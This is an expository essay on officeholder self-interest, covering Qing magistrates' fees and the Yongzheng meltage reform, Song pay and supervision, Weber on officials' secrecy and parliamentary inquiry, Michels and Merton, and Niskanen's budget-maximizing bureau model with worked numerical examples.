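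Regular transfers also had a drawback. In the last decade of the Qing, 70 to 80 percent of magistrates in Sichuan were only acting appointees, usually serving for about a year. A magistrate with debts and a single year to repay them had good reason to collect money quickly and little reason to care about the county's future. Supervision also suffered because superiors took money from their subordinates. According to Hickey, officials who had accepted gifts from subordinates came under heavy pressure to overlook their negligence or corruption, and usually gave in.

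Ni and Van estimate the chance of punishment from records of the Qianlong emperor's reign (1736–1795). There were about 20,000 ranked posts, so assuming three-year terms, officials served about 400,000 terms over the 60 years. The records show about 400 impeachments. If every official was corrupt to some degree, a corrupt official's chance of impeachment was about one in a thousand per term.

Most officials served several terms, and a man who served five would have faced about a one in 200 risk of impeachment over his career. If only half of officials were corrupt, the risk for a corrupt official would be twice that. The figure also leaves out demotions and dismissals without impeachment, which could end a career, but most of the impeachments never led to prosecution. Even with generous adjustments, an official had little reason to expect formal punishment for taking the usual fees.

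The few men whom the emperor punished severely had often done nothing unusual. He had one governor executed after a case in 1770 over presents from a subordinate, and another after a case in 1793 over fees to build an excursion boat for his mother. Each case involved only a few thousand taels. Ni and Van think that both men died mainly because they were already under investigation for administrative failures and the emperor distrusted them. If so, other officials learned from these executions to avoid the emperor's suspicion more than to avoid taking money.

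### Distance from Beijing

Sng argues that China's size greatly weakened these checks. When rebels captured Wuchang, about 1,000 kilometres from Beijing, in 1853, the news took eight days to reach the capital. Conditions also varied so much between regions that the court could not easily tell whether an unusual surcharge was extortion or a sensible response to local costs.

In his model, the threat of peasant revolt limits how much the emperor and his officials can take between them. Suppose peasants will tolerate losing 30 percent of their income. Near the capital, officials dare to take only 10 percent, so the emperor can safely tax 20. In a distant province they take 22 percent, and he can tax only 8. Peasants in both places carry the same burden, but the government looks far weaker in the distant province. This would explain how the Qing could have low official taxes while poor farmers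 still paid heavily. The model also predicts that economic growth makes matters worse, because it gives officials more to steal.

The evidence fits some of these predictions. Sng finds that regions near Beijing paid more land tax per head and had more counties relative to their area than distant ones, even after adjusting for regional differences. The government's revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century and then declined while the economy grew. The number of counties stayed near 1,500 as the population tripled, so the average number of people under each magistrate rose from slightly over 100,000 in 1700 to nearly 300,000 in 1850.

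But these tests cover where the state taxed and governed, and don't measure extortion directly. Deng has another explanation for low taxes. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor froze the total land and poll tax, partly out of the Confucian belief in light taxation and partly to win over Chinese subjects who resented Manchu rule. With a fixed total, tax per head would have fallen as the population grew, even if every official had been honest. War may also explain some regional differences. Sichuan is far from Beijing, but it was also badly damaged in the wars of the seventeenth century, and its tax payments did not return to Ming levels until the mid-eighteenth. Distance probably did make officials harder to watch, but Sng's results cannot show how much more they stole because of it.

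### The reform of the 1720s

The Qing made its most serious attempt to replace fees with proper pay under the Yongzheng emperor, who came to the throne in 1723. *The Magistrate's Tael* (Zelin 1984) describes the finances he inherited. The treasury in Beijing held only 8 million taels, about 27 percent of a year's central tax revenue, although the country was at peace and the court was frugal. Local treasuries in Shandong province were short by more than 600,000 taels. Some granaries that should have been full were half empty, and others existed only in the accounts.

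His father, the Kangxi emperor, had been reluctant to attack corruption, and Zelin suggests that he could not risk offending Chinese officials while Manchu rule was still new. Kangxi had said privately that he would consider a magistrate honest if his surcharge was no more than 10 percent of the regular tax. Magistrates justified such surcharges by saying that silver was lost when they melted down small pieces for shipment.

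The Yongzheng emperor turned this "meltage fee" into public revenue. Each province set a fixed percentage, about 12 percent on average, which officials could collect openly on top of the land and head taxes. The money stayed in the province and paid for administration, local projects, and an allowance to "nourish honesty" among officials. A governor-general with a basic salary of 180 taels now received 15,000 to 20,000 more. Across all officials, the allowances came to more than three times regular salaries.

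Zelin considers the reform a great achievement. Officials no longer needed illegal fees to do their jobs, and for the first time they had a reliable local income for budgeting and planning public works. She credits it with part of the peace and prosperity of the eighteenth century. But it did not last. The next ruler, the Qianlong emperor, worried that the policy went against the teaching of the ancient sages, but did not dare to reverse his father's policy. Zelin attributes the reform's failure more to the limits that China's economy and society placed on public finance. The government never established a rule for raising the allowances as costs rose, so inflation eroded them. Provincial governments later kept part of the money, and by 1908 magistrates in Hunan received an average of only 675 taels.

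Ni and Van argue that the new pay was far too low to make officials honest. In Sng's example, a tax agent who can extort $1,000 with a 20 percent chance of losing everything will stay honest only if his salary is above $4,000. The smaller the chance of being caught, the higher the salary has to be. Ni and Van estimate that even after the reform, officials in 1750 could have extorted about 13 times their pay. Assuming that punishment was as bad as losing 50 years' salary, they calculate that pay would have had to rise another 2.3 times if the chance of punishment was one in ten. If the chance was one in a thousand, pay would have had to rise more than 250 times and would have cost more than China's entire agricultural output.

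Ni and Van add that when nearly all officials are corrupt, any one of them is unlikely to be punished because he doesn't stand out. Raising salaries could then fail even where the same salaries would have kept officials honest in the first place. They think the reform might have worked if the emperor had also replaced the existing officials and improved supervision.

This is a reasonable explanation of why the reform could not last, but it is weaker evidence that the reform failed from the start. The one in a thousand figure comes from the Qianlong reign, which followed the Yongzheng emperor's. The Yongzheng emperor was much harsher on officials and had better information about them from secret reports, so the risk in his time may have been higher. The model also assumes that anyone who takes money illegally takes as much as possible. Zelin's account suggests that many officials took fees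 because they had no other way to pay their staff, and they could have taken less once they had a budget. Her account and the model could both be right if the reform worked while pay and scrutiny were high and weakened as both fell.

### Family interest and state policy

Officials could also serve themselves by supporting policies that suited their families. Yuhua Wang's *Blood is Thicker Than Water* (2022) studies this in the Song dynasty, when officials fought over reforms that began in 1069. The state faced enemies to the north and had spent more than 80 percent of its income on defence in 1065. The emperor's minister Wang Anshi proposed to strengthen the state with new taxes, military service for ordinary households and government loans to farmers.

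Many of these policies threatened rich local families. New land surveys found 34.7 million acres that landowners had kept off the tax registers, 54 percent of the national total, and moved some of the tax burden onto official families with large estates. The loans competed with landlords who lent to peasants at high interest. Local militias gave the state control over men who might otherwise have served in local elites' private forces.

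Yuhua Wang argues that an official's attitude to the reforms depended on where his relatives lived. A family concentrated in one area could protect itself and would gain little from taxes spent elsewhere, while a family spread across the country would find it cheaper to rely on a strong central government. To test this, he mapped the home towns of officials' relatives, using tomb inscriptions that named several generations of relatives by blood and marriage. He then used policy papers and other records to identify which major officials had supported the reforms.

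He found that officials whose relatives were more widely spread were more likely to support them, after adjusting for personal, family and regional characteristics. Broadstreet's *Love, Not War, Made the Chinese State* gives the examples of Wang Anshi, who had relatives all over the country, and Lu Gongzhu, a leader of the opposition, whose relatives lived mostly in nearby provinces.

A reply in the same journal, *Is Blood Thicker Than Water(-and-Earth)?*, disputes the result. It adds historical records to improve the sample and reports that the correlation does not hold when the control variables or the treatment of outliers change. The original study is therefore weak evidence that kinship determined votes on the reforms. The evidence that powerful families had hidden land from the tax registers does not depend on that study.

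If Yuhua Wang is right, the officials who supported the emperor and those who obstructed him were both following family interest. The supporters' interests happened to match what he wanted, which suggests that a ruler may be able to get loyal service by choosing people who will benefit from his success.

### The Song comparison

The Song dynasty also offers a rough test of whether examinations themselves led to self-serving government. It chose much of its political elite by examination, as the Ming and Qing did, but paid officials better. In 1012 annual salaries ranged from 96 to 4,800 strings of copper cash. The Ming scale of 1392 ran from 60 to 1,044 piculs of grain, each worth about one string. High Song officials therefore earned four to five times as much as their Ming successors, even before the value of Ming pay collapsed.

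Song officials also faced closer supervision. Several agencies watched local administrators, and so did their own assistants. Officials changed posts every three or four years. To be promoted, an official needed a superior to sponsor him and vouch for his integrity. The sponsor pledged his "entire being" as a guarantee, so he had a personal reason to check that the candidate was honest. Historians whom Ni and Van cite describe the result as very effective government.

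If this is right, the examinations could neither cause nor prevent large-scale extortion on their own, and pay and supervision would explain more of the difference between the dynasties. But nobody has an estimate of Song officials' illegal income to compare with Chang's figures for the Qing. The hidden land that the reformers discovered also shows that powerful families, including those of officials, avoided taxes on a huge scale. Song officials may have extorted less from the public while still protecting their own estates from taxes.

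The Qing also differed from the Song in other ways. It sold offices, so not all its officials were chosen by examination. The Song faced dangerous neighbours, which Ni and Van think may have discouraged corruption. The Song also had far more money to spend on administration. According to Wang, government revenue was 17.5 percent of the economy in the late eleventh century, while Deng accepts an estimate of 1 to 5 percent for the Qing. With so little revenue, the Qing could not easily have matched Song salaries.

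Ni and Van also compare China with England, where many officials owed their posts to political favour. Some eighteenth-century English officials held several posts and collected a salary for each while doing little work. But the law limited these payments, and taxpayers could challenge a tax or a collector's conduct in court. In 1636 Charles I had to defend one of his taxes before twelve judges and won by only seven to five. Ni and Van judge that English corruption did less damage than Chinese corruption, although England had not selected its officials by examination. The two countries differed in too many other ways for this to show that patronage was harmless, but it does suggest that letting the public challenge officials can matter a great deal. A Chinese emperor had to rely mostly on other officials to watch them.

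Pay and oversight can also affect who seeks office. Ni and Van argue that the examinations offered talented young men in late imperial China their best chance of becoming rich, because office brought in far more than any other career. The low salaries did not deter ambitious men, who knew that officials also collected fees. Better supervision might have changed how serving officials behaved and, in time, which families thought years of study were worthwhile.

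## Why did Weber expect trained officials to become a power of their own?

Max Weber (1864–1920), a German lawyer and economist who helped found sociology, thought highly of trained officials. In *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland* (1918), a pamphlet translated in his *Political Writings*, he wrote that he came from a family of officials and would be the last to let anyone stain their honour. But he also argued that German officials had failed whenever they dealt with political questions, and that parliament had no way to control them. He worried less about bribery than about the power of officials as a group, and he thought the arrangements that kept individual officials honest also helped give the group that power.

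### Closing the old routes to enrichment

Weber's fullest account of bureaucracy is a chapter of *Economy and Society*, which his widow published. It describes an ideal type, a deliberately pure model to compare with real governments, which are always mixed. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises the model as a hierarchy of professional, rule-bound and impersonal public servants who hold their posts on merit. Although Weber did not present these features as safeguards against corruption, nearly all of them block a way that earlier officials had profited from their posts.

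A modern official works in a bureau instead of at home and keeps public money apart from his own. A Qing magistrate had no clear line between the county's funds and his household's. Once that line exists, an auditor can compare the cash in the office with the books, and an official who keeps the difference is plainly stealing.

A fixed salary makes an official's income independent of what he collects. Weber describes an older arrangement in which the official owed his ruler a set amount and kept anything he raised beyond it. If a district owed 1,000 coins and the collector raised 1,300, he kept 300, so he had good reason to take as much as he could from taxpayers. A salaried collector gains nothing from the extra 300 unless he steals it. But a salary has this effect only if it is paid reliably. Weber noted that when a ruler's payments in kind became irregular, officials collected directly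 from taxpayers, with or without permission. Ming officials paid in pepper and horse peas were in this position.

The pension and the career ladder lead an official to plan further ahead. An official who expects decades of rising pay and a secure old age has less need to make his fortune quickly, and more to lose if his superiors dismiss him. The short-term acting magistrates of Sichuan had the opposite incentives.

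Expert training and examinations make it harder to sell a post or give it to a relative. Rulers who needed money for war or debts often sold offices, and Weber mentions that England sold army officers' commissions well into the nineteenth century. Written rules limit what an official can sell once he is in office. He has to treat like cases alike and record his decisions in files, and anyone who objects can appeal to his superior. The job also takes up his full working time, whereas earlier officials often governed as a sideline to their own affairs.

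None of this makes corruption impossible, since a clerk who follows every rule can still leave an application at the bottom of the pile until somebody pays him. But Weber thought bureaucracy was so much faster, more precise and more predictable than other forms of administration that it would displace them, much as machines had displaced hand production.

### What the master does not know

Weber compared a political master facing trained officials to a "dilettante facing the expert", whether that master was a king, a president, a parliament or the people. In the 1918 pamphlet he divided officials' knowledge into two kinds. Technical knowledge comes from training, and outsiders can acquire it too. Official information is the facts of particular cases, which officials learn from their files and daily work. A parliament can hire its own engineer, but that engineer will not know what the ministry's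 inspectors found inside a particular bridge.

Officials protect this second kind of knowledge by making it secret. In a passage that Healy quotes in *Official Secrets*, Weber says official secrets relate to technical knowledge roughly as a firm's commercial secrets relate to technological training. For example, many people may understand the chemistry of dyes, but only the firm has the recipe. Weber accepted that diplomacy and military planning need some secrecy, but he thought officials extended it far beyond such cases because it shielded them from criticism. He also thought they preferred a badly informed parliament because it was weak.

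*Weber*, in Harper's, translates the motive he gave for this as "a pure lust for power". The German phrase, printed alongside, means something closer to a sure instinct for power. The milder wording fits Weber's argument better, because officials can guard their files out of habit and professional pride without plotting anything.

Weber's main example was Prussia, the largest German state. Its rulers had been centralising its government since 1640, according to Derlien's *State and Bureaucracy in Prussia and Germany*. In the eighteenth century, Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and Weber says that officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. An absolute king was in some ways easier to ignore than a constitutional one, because he had no parliament or open public criticism to tell him what his officials were doing. The example is weaker than Weber makes it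 sound, since landowners also had strong reasons to keep their serfs, and officials may have been protecting the landowners.

Voting reform in Weber's time shows how officials' knowledge gave them power. Prussia gave richer taxpayers more weight in elections, and politicians kept proposing changes. *Max Weber and the Theory of Modern Politics* (Beetham, 1974) describes Weber's complaint that only the officials had the census figures needed to work out the effects of each proposal. The Prussian statistical bureau became expert at designing schemes that would keep Social Democrats out of parliament and limit the number of left liberals and Catholic Centre deputies. It could then present these schemes as the result of objective calculation.

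Suppose a district has 10,000 voters, 6,000 for the Social Democrat and 4,000 for the Conservative. A reform gives every man one vote, and men with enough property a second. The bureau's tables show that if the threshold is 10,000 marks, 1,500 Conservatives and 100 Social Democrats will qualify for the second vote, and the Social Democrat will win by 6,100 votes to 5,500. If it is 5,000 marks, 2,500 Conservatives and 300 Social Democrats will qualify, and the Conservative will win by 6,500 to 6,300. The officials recommend 5,000 marks and can even call it the more generous proposal, because more people get a second vote. Deputies can debate whether property should count, but without the tables they cannot see why the officials chose that figure.

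Officials stood to gain from such a result. Beetham notes that they came almost entirely from conservative social groups, and Weber wrote that the Conservative parties had a monopoly of office in Prussia. But conservative ministers may have wanted this result too, so it is harder to show that the officials departed from their assigned purpose. If so, the officials were serving their ministers and deceiving parliament. The case is good evidence that officials had power, but only partial evidence that they used it for themselves.

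### Hard to replace, and hard to join

A ruler who distrusts his officials cannot easily do without them. Their work depends on training, specialised tasks and long habit, and Weber thought that if it stopped, untrained citizens could hardly repair the resulting chaos. Officials also depend on the bureaucracy for their living and share an interest in keeping it going.

But he did not think that being indispensable was enough to make a group powerful. In a 1906 letter to the sociologist Robert Michels, he had observed that slaves were once even more necessary to the economy and had no power at all. Trained officials will also work for almost anyone who controls the top posts. An invading army only has to replace the senior men. When Bismarck resigned as chancellor in 1890, he was surprised that the ministers he had trained to obey him carried on without him. The essay *Max Weber* concludes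 that bureaucracy is largely a tool in practice as well as in theory, because somebody outside it has to set policy and back up officials with force.

Weber also saw why a ruler might keep control over individual officials. Ambitious juniors are always ready to take an inconvenient man's place, and an official with no private wealth can seldom afford to lose his post. Emperors in China had preferred officials chosen by examination to aristocrats for much the same reason. But a ruler who can dismiss any one official can still be weak against officials as a group, because the replacement he appoints will have the same training and rely on the same files.

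Examinations strengthen this common interest. Weber argued that educational certificates had taken the place of proof of noble ancestry, and that their holders used them to claim suitable marriages, steady promotion and salaries that matched their rank. He thought the widespread demand for more examinations came less from a love of learning than from a wish to limit the number of candidates. Because education was expensive, it also favoured families with property over talented people without it. Officials thus became what he called a status group, people who are bound together by shared honour, training and way of life and who defend their common standing.

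Weber used the same term for the literati, the scholar-officials of imperial China. They lived, or hoped to live, on prebends, which are incomes from land, taxes or fees that a ruler grants an official for life in return for real or nominal duties. Competition for posts kept them from uniting into a hereditary nobility, but they all had a stake in the system that supplied the posts.

Weber's modern official differs from China's imperial officials in what he studies and how he is paid. Chinese examinations tested whether a man had the literary culture of a gentleman, while modern ones test whether he knows law or administration. The modern official draws a salary from the treasury, but a Qing magistrate lived largely on fees. The word "prebend" fits the magistrate only loosely, because he rarely stayed long in one post, but the difference in pay explains why Weber thought a salary so important.

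Weber thought modern officials still partly followed the older pattern. They wanted security against dismissal, promotion by seniority, and posts reserved for people with the right certificates. All this encouraged them to treat public offices as prebends, or sources of income, for the educated. An official with these advantages no longer has to take anything from the public illegally, because the law gives him a secure income and keeps out competitors.

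### Michels and Merton

Michels described how leaders can come to put an organization first without being greedy. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied socialist parties and trade unions, above all the German Social Democrats, because their commitment to equality should have made them especially unlikely to develop a ruling group. Hundreds of thousands of members could not discuss every decision, so they needed full-time officials. The officials learned how to run meetings, newspapers and finances, and most members were glad to leave the work to them. Before long, members who wanted to challenge the leaders lacked the experience and information to do it.

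Leaders changed as well. A former mason who had spent ten years in a party office could not easily go back to laying bricks, so he depended on the party's survival. He might also sincerely believe that workers would be helpless without it. Both made him avoid strikes or protests that might lead the government to ban the party, even if the party existed to organise them. Michels called the tendency toward rule by a few the "iron law of oligarchy".

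Michels's phrase "iron law" is too strong. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two organised parties competed for office and sitting leaders regularly lost. The union was unusual in having many well-educated members and strong local branches, but it shows that an organised opposition can keep leaders replaceable. Civil servants rarely face elections of this kind, so Michels's argument about survival may apply more strongly to them than to the union officials he studied.

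In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton explained how the discipline that makes officials reliable can also defeat the purpose of their work. An office needs its staff to follow rules consistently, so it trains them to do so and rewards those who do. Over time, they come to value the rules as ends in themselves rather than as means, a change known as goal displacement. In a case that nobody foresaw, they apply the rule even though doing so defeats the rule's original purpose.

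Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew with Admiral Richard Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence, presumably to make sure that applicants had real ties to the country. He had spent part of that period with the expedition, on a ship under the American flag and at a base called Little America, which was strong evidence of such ties. Officials still ruled that he had broken his residence. They said that treating the base as American soil would mean deciding an international question outside their authority.

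The officials in the naturalization office gained security and an easy life from this decision, though no money, because following the rule meant they didn't have to defend an exception. One such decision is a mistake, but an office that regularly protected its staff in this way, harming applicants, would be captured.

Merton also thought that the career ladder weakened competition between officials. If promotion goes by seniority, colleagues have little to gain by exposing one another, and they tend to unite against outsiders. He cited an account of officials who felt slighted by a new political chief. They kept details from him so that he would make mistakes and take the blame, or brought him more documents than he could read. They used the information advantage that worried Weber because their pride was hurt. Weber tended to assume that officials act as a group, and Merton's argument helps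 explain how they come to do so.

### Can parliament find out for itself?

Weber wanted to keep trained officials and put them under politicians who could question them. German law let the national parliament, the Reichstag, criticise the government but gave it no right to investigate. He proposed committees with the power to summon officials, cross-examine witnesses and experts under oath, read files and inspect sites. He expected that the threat of an inquiry would usually be enough to make the heads of departments explain themselves, so parliament would not need to use this "right of inquiry" all the time.

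Weber believed Britain already worked this way, and that its committees also trained future ministers by making them master the details of government. A few German deputies managed this by hard work alone. He recalled Eugen Richter, who knew the budget so well that he could trace the war minister's spending down to the last canteen. Officials in that department told Weber that Richter annoyed them but they admired him.

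The other part of the remedy was leaders who would answer personally for their decisions. Weber held that an official should carry out policy conscientiously even when he disagrees with it, while a politician should resign if he cannot pursue the policies he believes in. He thought Germany had filled its top posts with men who had learned only the official's duty. Beetham reports that he blamed them for allowing or encouraging disastrous public statements by Kaiser Wilhelm II, for which none of them took responsibility. In 1909 he said that the United States, France and Britain had achieved more in foreign policy with partly corrupt officials than Germany had with morally impeccable ones. The comparison is weak, because foreign policy succeeds or fails for many reasons, but it shows that he did not think honesty was enough.

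Weber thought inquiries would not work if parliament still depended on officials for its facts. He wrote that only someone who can get the facts without relying on an official's good will can control that official in a particular case. Some of the powers he proposed meet this condition better than others. A witness under oath should not lie, but need not answer a question that nobody thinks to ask, and a file contains only what somebody chose to write down. Witnesses may also be afraid. Weber told of a worker at a Prussian state coal mine who asked in court whether he would keep his job if he told the truth. The director of mines, who was present, refused to answer.

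Outside experts can help if they have facts of their own. If a committee asks why army boots cost 12 marks a pair, the ministry's books will show that it paid 12 marks. A bootmaker may say that he could supply the same boots for 8, which the committee could never have learned from the books. He may also be lying to win the contract, so the committee should ask several of his competitors. Weber thought that only businesses knew their own field better than officials did, because their mistakes cost them money. But a parliament may free itself from officials only to depend on an industry, which can lead to the kind of capture that Stigler described.

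There may be no outside supplier to ask about a battleship or a secret negotiation. Early in 1917, German naval leaders promised that unrestricted submarine warfare would force Britain to seek peace within months. In July the deputy Matthias Erzberger challenged the navy's figures in the Reichstag's main committee. He could do this partly because the promised date was approaching and Britain was still fighting. By then the campaign had helped to bring the United States into the war.

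Rulers used an older method of setting experts against one another in councils and listening to them argue. Weber thought this had helped kings use experts without losing power to them, although it was slow and tended to disappear when governments needed quick decisions. It also works less well if all the experts belong to the same profession and protect it.

Germany later adopted the right of inquiry. *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities* describes it as an integral part of both the Weimar constitution of 1919 and the later Bonn constitution, with powers to take evidence that normally belong to criminal investigations. But according to Loewenberg, in *Parliamentarism in Western Germany*, the Reichstag never became an important supervisory body under either the Empire or the Weimar Republic. Weimar's deeply divided parties and short-lived governments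 make it hard to judge Weber's idea from this case, but it does show that a legal power to investigate is not enough to make a parliament an effective supervisor. The majority in a parliament usually supports the government and rarely wants to embarrass it, which is why the Federal Constitutional Court's 2002 ruling on the powers of minorities in committees of inquiry mattered.

Parliamentary inquiry therefore works best after a visible failure or where outsiders hold independent evidence, and worst on routine matters that only officials understand. Niskanen later built his model on the advantage this knowledge gives officials over the legislature.

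### Honour and reputation

Another reply to Weber is that professional norms and concern for reputation restrain officials even when nobody is checking. He partly agreed. After the war, when socialists attacked officials' social prestige, he answered that the officials' code of honour was necessary for integrity and that corruption would spread without it. But officials also learned from this code to think themselves more competent and impartial than members of parliament. The code that kept an official from taking a bribe could therefore also encourage him to withhold information from parliament for what he thought was the good of the country.

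Researchers now study a similar idea called public service motivation. James Perry and Lois Wise introduced it in *The Motivational Bases of Public Service* (1990), arguing that some people are drawn to government by a sense of duty, by compassion or by the chance to shape policy. Much of the evidence comes from surveys, in which people have good reason to describe themselves as public-spirited. Experiments are more convincing. In one that Nicola Bellé published in 2013, nurses at an Italian public hospital assembled more surgical kits after meeting someone who had benefited from such work. This is good evidence that a sense of purpose can increase effort, but the experiment did not test whether the nurses would vote to cut their own department.

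The political scientist Daniel Carpenter puts more weight on reputation. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he argues that the United States Post Office and Department of Agriculture gained freedom to develop new programmes in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries because farmers, businesses and reformers trusted them to do useful work. The Interior Department lacked such a reputation and did not gain the same freedom. Officials who want this kind of trust have a selfish reason to do their jobs well.

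His *Reputation and Power* (2010) applies the argument to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. The agency won wide admiration after its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Its staff then had a reputation to protect, and so a strong reason to resist pressure from drug companies.

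A good reputation also makes officials harder to overrule, but it does not always lead them to the best decision. When the FDA approves a dangerous drug, newspapers will find the victims, but the people who might have lived if it had approved a good drug sooner are much harder to identify. An agency that wants to avoid blame may therefore be too cautious, even when every reviewer is honest. Reputation also depends on what outsiders can see. Patients and doctors eventually notice a dangerous drug, but the deputies who voted on Prussia's electoral reforms could not see the calculations behind them.

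## What does Niskanen's model of the budget-maximizing bureaucrat show?

William Niskanen worked as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and at the US Department of Defense before he wrote about bureaucracy. According to *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer, 2013), economists of the time usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures. Niskanen assumed that officials have their own aims, as business managers do, and worked out what a bureau would then produce.

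His 1971 book grew out of a short article, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen 1968), which made two assumptions. The first is that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible total budget, as long as it covers the cost of what he has promised to produce. The second is that the bureau trades a whole output for a whole budget. A navy, for example, offers the legislature a year of defence for a single sum, whereas a baker sells loaves one at a time and customers stop buying when another loaf is not worth its price. In the model, the legislature, or sponsor, must accept the bureau's offer or do without.

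Suppose a town values its first fire engine at 100, a second at 70 and a third at 10, and each costs 60. If the town could buy them one at a time, it would buy two and gain 50. The fire department instead offers three engines for 180. The town has no reason to refuse, because the three are worth exactly 180 to it, but the loss of 50 on the third engine cancels the gain of 50 on the first two. The department can make this offer because the town does not know that two engines would cost only 120.

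### Niskanen's numbers

Let Q be the quantity that the bureau produces. The sponsor values one more unit at a − bQ, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Adding up the value of all the units gives the largest budget that the sponsor would pay:

B = aQ − (b/2)Q²

The lowest total cost of producing them is

TC = cQ + dQ²

where c is the unit cost at very low output and d shows how fast unit costs rise. The budget just covers the cost when the two expressions are equal. Dividing both by Q and rearranging gives

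Q = 2(a − c)/(b + 2d)

Niskanen calls a bureau that stops at this point budget-constrained. Its head would like to expand it further, but the budget would then no longer cover its costs.

Some bureaus stop earlier because the sponsor wants no more output. Another unit is worth nothing to the sponsor when a − bQ = 0, or Q = a/b, so producing more would not raise the budget. A bureau that stops there is demand-constrained. Every bureau in the model produces the smaller of the two quantities.

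In Niskanen's own example, a = 200, b = 1, c = 75 and d = 0.25. The two limits on output are 166.7 and 200 units, so the bureau produces the lower amount, 166.7. Its budget and its cost are both 19,444. A competitive industry would produce 100 units and sell them at 100 each. Buyers would pay 10,000 for goods worth 15,000 to them, leaving a consumer surplus of 5,000, while the bureau leaves no surplus. The bureau's last unit is worth about 33 to the sponsor and adds about 158 to the cost.

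Under this arrangement, the bureau's suppliers receive a surplus of 3,472, compared with 1,250 under competition. Their surplus is the amount they receive beyond the least they would have accepted. Niskanen therefore expected the bureau and its suppliers to defend this arrangement long after the public had stopped gaining from it.

An auditor would find no waste in this bureau, because its spending equals the lowest cost of producing 166.7 units. The loss comes from the 66.7 units beyond the competitive output, and the accounts do not record what those units were worth to anyone.

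A demand-constrained bureau does waste money. Suppose new equipment cuts c from 75 to 25. The bureau could now cover the cost of 233 units, but it stops at 200 because the sponsor would pay nothing for more. Its budget is 20,000 and its lowest possible cost is 15,000, which leaves 5,000 to spend on things it does not need. An auditor could find this money, but the bureau has no incentive to help, or even to learn its own lowest cost. Niskanen expected bureaus to be careful with money when they were new or their costs were rising, and careless when they were older or demand was growing fast. He thought this explained why the economist Gordon Tullock had seen some bureaus trying to save money while others, or even the same ones, wasted huge amounts.

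### Public-spirited officials

Niskanen did not think officials had to be greedy to maximize their budgets. He listed what a bureau head might want, including salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage, ease of running the bureau, and ease of making changes. He argued that all of these increase with the budget, so the budget is a fair proxy for what officials want, even if they care little about money and mainly want to make changes in the public interest.

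The head of a vaccination service, for example, may care nothing about her own salary and still want a larger budget, because she needs nurses, clinics and refrigerators to reach more children. She sees the children her service has missed, but not what another department could have done with the same money. She may ask for the 166.7 units sincerely. Her service would still be captured if it routinely grew this way and gave its officials more power and better careers at the public's expense.

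Niskanen had little evidence for this claim. He observed that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had greatly increased their bureaus' budgets, but officials who expand their bureaus may be more likely to become famous. Budget size also fails as a proxy for the goals of a reformer who wants to close an obsolete programme, and a large bureau is seldom easier to run than a small one. The claim is most convincing for officials who believe in what their bureau produces and want more of it.

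### From the whole budget to the surplus

In the model's most common case, bureaus produced too much but wasted nothing. Niskanen did not believe this, because his experience in government had suggested that waste was widespread. To resolve the problem, Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, two professors in Quebec, argued in 1974 that officials value the discretionary budget, the difference between what the sponsor pays and the lowest cost of producing the output the sponsor expects.

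In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman illustrates the point with two imaginary officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and his office. Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would prefer Bernie's job, even though Abe's budget is ten times as large.

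Niskanen (1975), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, accepted the criticism and rebuilt the model. Officials now care about income and about benefits such as leisure, comfort and other people's respect. Both depend on the bureau's output and its discretionary budget. Let β measure how strongly output affects an official's rewards, and γ how strongly the discretionary budget does. In the notation of the 1968 article, the official prefers

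Q = [(β + γ)/(β + 2γ)] × 2(a − c)/(b + 2d)

If only output matters (γ = 0), the fraction in square brackets equals one and the original result returns. If only the discretionary budget matters (β = 0), the fraction is a half. Applied to the 1968 example, the formula gives these results:

| What affects the official's rewards | Output | Budget | Lowest cost | Discretionary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
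| Output only | 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |
| Both equally | 111.1 | 16,049 | 11,420 | 4,630 |
| Discretionary budget only | 83.3 | 13,194 | 7,986 | 5,208 |

In every row the sponsor pays exactly what the output is worth to it and so gains nothing, but the kind of harm depends on what the official wants. An official who wants only a large budget gives the public too much of the service, at the lowest possible cost. An official who wants only the surplus produces half as much and charges about 65 percent more than it costs. The second official has a strong reason to hide his costs, because if the sponsor learned from an audit that 7,986 was enough, he could not expect 13,194 the following year.

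Managers of private firms often receive a share of the profit, but civil service rules forbid the official from keeping any of the 5,208, so he has to spend it inside the bureau. He can hire more staff than the work requires, furnish better offices, or let everybody work at a comfortable pace. These benefits serve officeholder interest as much as a bribe does, though each can look like a reasonable expense.

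A junior official could report the true costs and hope that the sponsor would promote him. Niskanen thought this was rare because senior officials share the benefits with the subordinates who know enough to expose them. A subordinate who did so would give up a comfortable job for a small chance of better pay. Merton had attributed the same silence to seniority and pride, and Niskanen added a material reason.

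Some of the surplus also goes to politicians. Niskanen (1996), in *A Reassessment*, describes legislators who threaten a bureau with closer scrutiny until it places jobs and contracts where they want them. In return, they let the bureau spend the rest as it likes. The two sides disagree about how to divide the surplus, but neither has enough reason to return it to taxpayers.

By then Niskanen regarded budget maximization as a special case. It fitted officials devoted to a particular policy or programme, whom the economist Anthony Downs called "zealots". A zealot keeps waste down because he would rather spend the money on more output. Niskanen expected zealots usually to lose to colleagues and politicians who benefited from the surplus. He considered himself a zealot for efficiency, and his long career had convinced him that individuals could do little to reduce waste unless the institutions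 changed.

A public-spirited official fits the 1968 model well because she wants more output, but she has no obvious use for an idle assistant. The revised model's worst results therefore depend on more self-interest than the original's do.

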